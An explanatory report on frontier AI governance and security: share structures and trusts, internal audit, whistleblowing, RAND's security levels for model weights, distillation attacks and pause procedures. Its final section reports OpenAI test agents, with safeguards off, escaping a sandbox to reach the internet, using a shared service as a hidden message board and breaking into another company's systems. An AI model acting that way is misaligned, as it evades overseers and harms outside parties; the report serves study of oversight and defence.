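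On 29 April 2026 Anthropic expanded the trust's powers. It can now call for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. It can also decide that the published version of a report leaves out too much for outsiders to assess. If that report covers a model that can automate AI research, the decision triggers an outside review. These powers help the trust get information but don't let it stop a release. The board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy itself.

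Google DeepMind's internal governance body has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, because a general release at a critical level needs its agreement. The February 2025 version of the framework named some candidates for the role, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, but all of them are within Google. DeepMind is a subsidiary, so anyone there who wanted to overrule the leadership would have to go to Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes.

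### Building an internal audit function

Outside specialists already test particular models for developers, and security firms certify particular systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone checks whether a developer as a whole follows its own safety framework. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for this kind of check and report the results to the board or its equivalent, but each company can choose how to organise the work.

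The company would start by appointing a chief audit executive who reports to the board. This person would study the business and its risks, list everything that could need an audit, and propose a plan for the coming months. Once the board approved the plan, auditors would carry it out and report their findings directly to the board, bypassing the executives whose work they examined.

Gomez and colleagues divide what can be audited into the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. In an audit of the model, auditors check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters withstand a determined attack. This gets closest to the source of the danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a launch and goes out of date as soon as someone invents a new jailbreak. An audit of the systems covers access controls, logging, monitoring and incident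 response, and ordinary technology auditors can do much of it. In an audit of governance, auditors check whether release decisions followed the rules and whether objections reached the people who should have heard them. This kind of audit costs least and stays valid longest.

A developer with no audit function could reasonably begin by auditing its governance, since outsiders already examine some of its models and almost nobody examines its decisions. It should not stop there, because an auditor could find every required signature on a test that measured the wrong thing.

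The paper leans towards a mixed audit team, with an internal chief and outside specialists. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but they are less independent than an outside firm because they work alongside the people they audit. Using an outside firm means sharing secrets beyond the company. With a mixed team, the chief can limit the most sensitive material to a few insiders and send the rest to the outside specialists.

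The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a release procedure exists. Checking whether anyone followed it requires internal reports, incident records and interviews with staff, and checking whether the safeguards worked requires logs, code and test results as well. The paper suggests ways to limit the exposure of confidential information, such as clean rooms, where auditors can read material but not remove it, and access that expires after a set time.

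There are several arguments against the idea. Developers were releasing a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after about three releases. More frequent audits would take time from safety engineers who have little to spare. Giving auditors access to technical records would also give spies more people to bribe or hack. Jonas Schuett, whose earlier work on the subject Gomez and colleagues build on, doubted how independent an auditor could stay in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Auditors also need a clear standard. They can check whether a company ran a promised test, but they would have very little basis for judging whether it had made "a strong argument".

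The paper is a design study, so its case rests on experience in other industries, where the record is mixed. Banks' internal auditors, for example, did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. The case is good for checking whether a company kept its written commitments, but weak for judging whether those commitments were enough. Anthropic already does something like the first kind of check. It regularly reviews its own compliance and, about once a year, pays an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The outside review covers procedures, not outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the officer approved a Risk Report without assessing whether they should have.

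### Reporting a breach from inside

An employee may notice a breach months before auditors arrive. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

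In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version of the detailed rules, which staff had received in February. It added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route is probably the more useful change, because few people want to accuse a colleague in writing when they aren't sure what the policy requires. That has become harder to know since the policy's rewrite in February 2026.

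Such channels can fail when a policy replaces rules with judgement, as much of the rewrite does. Under the old rule, an employee could report that the company had released a model without the required safeguards. Many decisions are now left to the chief executive and the officer, and an employee who thinks they judged badly has no breach to report. Employees therefore also need a channel for raising serious disagreements, with the same protection and the same route to the board.

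Reporting channels also fail when a complaint goes to the person it is about. Anthropic's policy guarantees that complaints about the officer reach the board, but doesn't guarantee this for complaints about the chief executive. Channels fail, too, when employees never see the problems they would need to report. Anthropic does fairly well here, sharing complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff who hold regular clearance. Any employee who has the complete report could notice if the public version left out something important.

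Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the practice once it became public. Anthropic now promises that its non-disparagement clauses will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the clauses exist. Staff who would rather report concerns to a government depend on whistleblower law, which companies do not control.

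### When the leaders are the danger

Executives could misuse a model on purpose, as well as go wrong through the haste or optimism discussed so far. Staff often use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and someone with enough access could retrain a model to serve one person while it behaved normally for everyone else. A chief executive is the hardest insider to restrain, because the people who monitor the systems work for the chief executive.

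Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models can automate AI research make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest access would get no significant help towards a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, with compartments, controls or monitoring to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it.

It is also only a recommendation to the industry. At this level, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. That monitoring was not yet due when the company declared the threshold met. Logs will restrain a chief executive only if the alerts reach someone whose job does not depend on the chief executive, and Anthropic has not named such a person in its policy. It could send every alert about a senior executive straight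 to a board committee at almost no cost.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

A board can dismiss a chief executive, so the last word belongs to whoever elects the board. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for that sale, describes five classes of share:

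| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary owners | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote between all holders |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
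| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The founders vote the special share as a block. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* reports that if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote every outside investor.

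The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders fill the other three through their share. The trust's majority is not fully secure, however. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of these four seats and put it to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

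If the three directors elected by the founders wanted to release a model and the four chosen by the trust did not, the trust's side would win by four votes to three. But the director in the special seat might side with the founders. The trust could try to remove that director, but the committee could refer the matter to the staff, and if the staff supported the founders, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is right for this seat, though they would still need its occupant to take their side.

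An empty seat can also help the founders. The LessWrong writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. Amodei, as chief executive, would therefore have won a three-to-three split. A trust that wants to keep its majority has to fill its seats quickly.

The trustees choose who joins them. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth place was vacant. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its new right to call in outside reviewers makes up for some of this. Its secrecy is harder to excuse, because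 outsiders cannot judge how secure a check the trust is without knowing who can abolish it. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so loops could only presume that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque.

### OpenAI's board and foundation

On 17 November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, so the episode is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous release. But it does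 show that the legal power to dismiss someone is of little use if the staff are ready to quit and the board hasn't persuaded them of its reasons.

Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in some disputes of this kind. They might well back a popular founder against four trustees they have never met, particularly if a delay threatened the value of their shares. But many of them joined because of the company's safety promises, and at least 200 will have read the full Risk Report.

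OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the operating company and can remove them, although it held only about a quarter of the shares at the time. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require stronger safeguards or halt a release. The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates these terms, describes a weaker committee. The flaw is that the two boards overlapped almost completely when the new structure began, so most of the foundation's directors were overseeing themselves. Altman sat on both boards, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

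### The case for and against founder control

Founder control protects a company from investors who would punish it for caution, so founders who care about the risks are freer to act on that concern. Anthropic paused new advanced models in the same month that it sold shares to the public. A fund that disliked such a pause at an ordinary listed company could campaign to replace the directors, but at Anthropic the campaign would fail because, according to its filing, public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which makes its directors harder to sue over the pause.

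Investors have come to accept such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns can reassure shareholders, but they don't measure safety. They also don't show that extra votes improve performance, because founders of the most promising companies may be in the best position to demand them.

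One argument against giving founders a controlling vote is that it shields them from shareholders' pressure to hurry but not from the fear of losing to rivals. By Mowshowitz's reading, the filing presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to competitors if it does not get there. A controlling vote also removes a check on misuse. Sam Bowman proposed the LeCun Test for safety policies, but it can also be applied to share structures by imagining the same 50.1% in the hands of founders who think the dangers are mostly nonsense, or who want the model for themselves. Public shareholders would be powerless, leaving only the trust, its four directors and the staff to stop them.

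Founder control is therefore easier to defend where someone else can still say no. Anthropic's version would be considerably safer if its trust had a published agreement, full membership and at least one member who knows AI safety well. The founders could agree to this without giving up any votes. Their share of control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's share doesn't expire, so after the founders go, trustees who pick their own successors will still elect most of the board, and the public will elect the rest.

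## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

A company's board, officers and auditors have no power over a thief who has copied its model weights. The filters, monitoring and account controls stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can remove the model's trained refusals with some further training. The developer can't recall the copy, and pausing its own work wouldn't stop the thief from using and improving the stolen model.

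Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Prices have changed a great deal since then, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

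### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats.

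RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. It listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It usually included a route if someone had already used it in the real world or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts rated each route's feasibility for each class from 1 to 5, assuming the target was a technology company with ordinary defences. If a route scored above 1 for a class, RAND included a defence against it in the security level meant to stop that class. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

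| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, well-guarded encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-risk programme, two independent layers of defence |
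| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption even while the weights are in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much effort the attacker devotes to the target. The leading states can run standard operations more than 100 times a year, but they can devote their full effort to only a handful of targets, and a company's weights might become one of them.

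Strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another. A developer could have excellent software security and still have its model stolen because an engineer left a copy on a less secure machine or took a bribe.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that completes the SL2 list can therefore be fairly confident of the protection it provides, while one that completed the SL5 list would have a system that, in RAND's cautious definition, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. RAND also warned that public cases understate the threat, because most of the best attacks never become public.

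### What the defences cost researchers

The most direct defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Copies accumulate easily because long training runs regularly save checkpoints so that they can restart after a fault. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't adequately cover who can access it.

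RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better tools can resolve much of this disagreement. Most employees need to run or adjust the model, and a narrow software interface can let them do so without handling the weights file. This arrangement most hinders researchers who study a model's inner workings, including some safety researchers, because they often want to examine the weights in ways that no tool yet supports.

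If two people must approve every sensitive operation, a thief has to recruit or deceive both of them. The rule causes delays, especially when a training run fails at night and only one of the two is awake. The company can also lose the protection without noticing if busy colleagues get used to approving requests they haven't read.

Insider-risk programmes affect the whole workplace. At SL3 the company watches for unusual behaviour around the weights and trains staff to report concerns. At SL4 it also periodically tests employees' integrity and vets investors. Most of the people being watched will have done nothing wrong, and researchers who dislike the atmosphere can easily find work at a less careful rival.

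Isolation disrupts work more than any other security measure. In a fully isolated facility, engineers cannot connect an outside device to the network, even to fix an urgent fault in a live product. RAND found that experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and that their estimates of both the benefits and the harms varied widely.

### How long it takes to send out a stolen model

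Another defence is to send a frontier model's written answers out through a connection too slow to carry its weights. A company can do this because the weights are enormous and the answers are small. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

The time needed to copy stolen weights out of a network is the file size divided by the connection speed. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a decent home connection, a thief could send them out in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days.

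The real time could be much shorter. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut 185 days to about 46. Someone with access to several lines could use them all at once, and someone who walked out with a drive wouldn't need a line. Even 185 days may not be long enough to detect the theft, since RAND notes that the most persistent hacking groups usually go undetected for years. But a thief who used all of a line's capacity would block the company's own traffic and attract attention. Using only a tenth of it would stretch the theft to about five years, and by then the model would probably be worth very little.

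Strict limits on outgoing data suit a model that a company uses only internally far better than one it sells to the public. A data centre that streams text to a million people at once, at 50 tokens a second each and 4 bytes a token, needs a connection of 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief with full use of that connection could send out the weights in under three hours. If the company split its customers among 100 sites, each with its own limit, the theft would take nearly 12 days, but the company would have 100 copies of the weights to guard.

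### The 2026 standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something a company could build. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They wrote it mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, they argue, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from customers, which makes the model easier to cut off from the outside world.

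A researcher who wanted to try a new training method under this standard would enter a windowless, shielded area through a pair of interlocking doors. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The researcher would write the code on a network with no connection to the internet and could test it there in a confined environment. Code that needed direct access to the weights would have to pass further tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it could run in a "weight enclave", a more isolated part of the network within a single building. Nobody may write code interactively inside the enclave, and two people must approve operations on the weights. The results leave through a line with a speed limit built into the hardware, and this limit would hold even if an attacker had defeated all the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model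 is much larger than the output that has to leave.

The draft covers only the measures with the longest lead times, such as putting up shielded buildings and training a vetted workforce. Chips have to be planned even earlier, because a customer can influence their security only while the manufacturer is still designing them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to keep other software out of their memory, and Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control this itself. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

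The design could rule out some current ways of training models, such as training one model across several distant sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Attackers can also still hide harmful material in the outside data that a model learns from, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated adversary. The same defenses should make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out, but the draft has no measures specifically for that. This worry is less remote since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

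Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though the task force says this does not mean they endorse all of it. The draft adds to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, so that companies already using the catalogue can see what is new. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on this standard and on a RAND standard for SL3 at a July workshop, and invited comments until 25 September on its own draft framework for AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, notes that regulators have often come to expect what NIST's security publications recommend, so companies could face some pressure to follow even a voluntary framework.

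### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A rival may gain more from learning how a company trains its models than from stealing one of them. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival who stole a year's worth of ideas could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power, and could use the same ideas again in the next model. The thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal gang would gain much less from a training method than a well-funded laboratory would.

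Limits on outgoing data don't protect research secrets. A page of 4,000 characters, enough to describe many training methods, would pass through the 1-megabit-per-second line in about three hundredths of a second. Someone could also memorize it. Participants in the study said that even the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are spread across code, documents, messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has to use them.

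Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors and set out five security levels, matched to the same classes of attacker as before. They recommend compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete secret. For instance, the team that cleans the training data would not learn the full training method. The first two levels consist mainly of good corporate practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate networks and an insider-risk programme. At the fourth and fifth, researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded facilities and accept limits on remote work, travel and whom they talk to.

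These restrictions would probably disrupt research more than protecting the weights would, because researchers get many of their ideas by talking to people on other teams. They would also make it harder for safety researchers to learn how a model came to behave as it does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas deserve protection, but recognise that sharing some of them benefits science and society. A company has to decide for itself which ideas to protect, and it has a commercial reason to call almost everything a secret.

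The study's evidence is thinner than the evidence on weights. It relies mainly on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. They gave yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it is especially likely to work.

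### Thefts, leaks and break-ins so far

The clearest recent criminal case involved technical information rather than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google had given him access to the material for his job, so he didn't need to hack anything.

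The weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had also leaked irretrievably by 2024, according to RAND. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023, and Mistral confirmed a leak in early 2024. Both companies had already shared copies with outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer, but both show how little a company can do once a copy has leaked.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists several security lapses at AI companies. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed its Mythos model early through a badly configured website system, and later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, outsiders were able to use Mythos through a contractor's access. None of these incidents exposed a frontier model's weights,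 but a company that makes basic mistakes with its website may be making similar ones elsewhere.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit if it learned of the weakness from people who meant to report it. Stealing the weights also takes much more than getting into a company's systems, which is why RAND wants several independent layers of defence. But AI tools now let three people attempt what used to need a larger team, so defences that were good enough against criminals in 2024 may no longer be.

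### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, the competitor asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original and lacks the developer's filters and monitoring. The competitor also decides which requests, if any, the copy will refuse.

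In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation attacks on AI models. The campaigns targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its AI models.

RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many questions a customer can ask from one account. A rival can get round this by opening more accounts. With 10,000 accounts and 100 questions a day from each, it would collect a million answers a day, and each account would look like it belonged to a keen customer. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that cover a subject too systematically. It can also show only the model's final answer, because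 the working is especially useful for training a rival model, but this makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its conclusion.

Direct questioning may be the easier kind of attack to stop. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to prevent. The original customers really had those conversations, so the developer would have seen nothing unusual at the time.

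Better protection of the weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the answers that the developer sells. Only a model with no outside users is safe from this, and developers earn most of their money from models with outside users.

### Where the companies stand

Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard makes it highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights. The standard does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, or by about ten other groups with similar means. Since May 2025 it has also excluded sophisticated insiders, including people who can request access to systems that process the weights.

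Leaving these employees out matters more than Anthropic implies when it argues that there are few of them. A hacker who takes over one of their laptops gets the same access. RAND therefore treats insiders and outside hackers together, noting that defences against insiders also work against attackers who impersonate them. RAND's SL3 explicitly includes insider threats, so Anthropic, by its own description, falls somewhat short of that level.

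Outside estimates agree fairly well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 in spring 2026. On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also places both below SL3, but the Faisal, Rosen and Mehta accounts all come from the same newspaper report.

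Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can't see how many people have access or how the company stores its keys. It matters less for the main finding, because Anthropic had said in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new kinds of attack were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

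Anthropic has begun implementing parts of SL4. It runs only approved programs on some systems and limits outgoing data, although it enforces that limit in its network equipment rather than in dedicated hardware, as RAND recommends. OpenAI has published less detail. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo complains that OpenAI commits to no concrete security measures even for models that could make biological attacks more likely, and that Google DeepMind plans only SL2 for some comparably dangerous models. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, so he is judging the companies by his own scale.

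A developer could tell outsiders much more about its security without helping a thief. It could publish how many people can access the weights, which kinds of attacker it does not expect to stop, and whether an outside team with an employee's access has recently tried and failed to steal a model. Anthropic already publishes some of this.

### When a company needs protection against states

People in this debate disagree about whether a company must have SL5 when AI first speeds up AI research substantially or can wait until models are far more powerful. None of them thinks a company must reach SL5 today.

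The argument for having this security early is that a model that speeds up research is the one a rival state would most want to steal. The theft would give the state both a strong model and a way to build stronger ones, and the developer would lose any lead it might have used to slow down and test its models properly. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues chose a company approaching automated research as their main case.

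One argument for delaying the strongest security is that it slows research. A company that adopts it alone may fall behind rivals who don't, leaving a less secure developer in the lead. In his checklist, Sam Bowman calls for protection against the most capable states only after transformative AI arrives. By then, models may also do much of the security work, such as finding flaws in old code and rewriting it. Before then, a model that makes research 20% faster would be worth stealing, but perhaps not worth a state's full effort.

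The dispute is largely about how much warning a company will get. If the facilities take two years to build, and models go from speeding up research slightly to speeding it up enormously in one year, a company that waits for the first clear sign before building will finish a year late. This supports Nevo's argument that the United States should develop the means to reach SL5 now and decide later when to switch them on, which need not slow AI research in the meantime. AI can help with the software later, but it will do much less to speed up construction or chip design.

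By this reasoning the industry is already behind. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. The task force wrote in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 would probably arrive after automated research if companies carried on as they were. A company that automates research before it reaches SL5 can slow its research, accept the risk of theft, or protect its most dangerous models first.

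*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models that are riskier than the company's best public one, and giving them at least SL4-style protection. Internal models often include versions without refusals and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Fewer people use these models, so they are easier to isolate. The plan works best when an internal model is much more capable than anything on sale. If the main difference is that it lacks refusals, a thief could steal the less protected public model and remove its refusals.

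Companies could pay for much of this themselves. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is huge but not impossible for an industry in which investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Besides the expense, a company that invests heavily while its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage, and its incentive to invest is weaker because much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

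Companies cannot buy everything that SL5 requires. Private employers cannot carry out the background checks that governments use for secret work, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private vetting could be good enough. A company also cannot easily find out which of its employees a foreign intelligence service has approached, or test its defences against the secret methods of the best state hackers. It could build most of an SL5 facility and still have no reliable way to know whether it worked. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies, and Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility.

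In Nevo's plan, the government would own the secure data centres and private partners would help run them. This would make it much harder for a foreign state to steal a model, but it would bring a different risk, because the host government could take control of one much more easily. A company that accepts such government help should settle beforehand who may use the models there and who outside the government can check how they are used.

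## Pausing work and handling incidents

Besides protecting a model from theft, a developer must be able to stop its own work when a model does something nobody intended or proves more capable than its safeguards allow for. A promise to pause is hard to keep. Suppose a company has promised to halt training if a model escapes from its test environment, and an alert on a Saturday night suggests that one has. The engineer on duty doesn't know whether a suspicion is enough and can't reach the executive who could approve a halt. Several teams are running copies of the model under different names, so the engineer couldn't stop them all anyway. The company has also promised the finished model to a large customer by the end of the month. Training will probably continue until Monday without anyone deciding to break the promise.

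### What a company needs before it has to stop

The company needs written triggers that a tired engineer can recognise. One useful trigger is "A model reached the internet from an environment with no internet access". "A model behaved in a worrying way" is too vague, because people will argue about what counts as worrying. Triggers based on a model's abilities also have to go off early. Sam Bowman wanted tests with a buffer that would warn the company before the dangerous ability emerges. Without that buffer, a company may discover afterwards that it trained a model under security that was too weak for it.

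An AI developer must always have someone on duty with the authority to stop work without asking permission. That person also needs an incentive to use that authority, because an engineer who halts a run over a false alarm has to face colleagues who lost a week's work, while letting a doubtful run continue usually draws no complaints. A company can correct this by promising not to punish false alarms and by reviewing decisions to continue as carefully as decisions to stop.

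The person on duty also needs a list of the pieces of work they can stop separately, and a tool for stopping each one. If the only option is to shut down all research, people will do nothing except in the worst cases. The list has to include old and experimental copies of models, which are easy to forget.

A developer can pause only for as long as it can cover its costs. Suppose it spends $2 billion a month on data centres and staff, and earns $1.5 billion a month from its existing models. To delay its next model by three months, it needs $1.5 billion in reserve, or $2.4 billion if it also loses a fifth of its revenue to a rival's newer model. It can't keep a promise to pause for that long if it has already committed the money to buying chips.

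Customer contracts can also make it harder to pause. If a developer has promised a named model by a fixed date, delaying that model breaches the contract. Promising the best model it has available avoids this problem. Customers also need an older model to fall back on if the developer has to withdraw the one they use.

Before it pauses any work, the company should also write down its conditions for restarting and who approves the restart. Pressure to resume grows every day, and people under pressure tend to accept whatever evidence they have. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped some tests and restarted them about two days later, and within a week its models had broken into another company's systems.

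### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes what its staff saw and decided.

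The first clear warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent, a model working through a task by itself, use a shared software service as a message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its significance.

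On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

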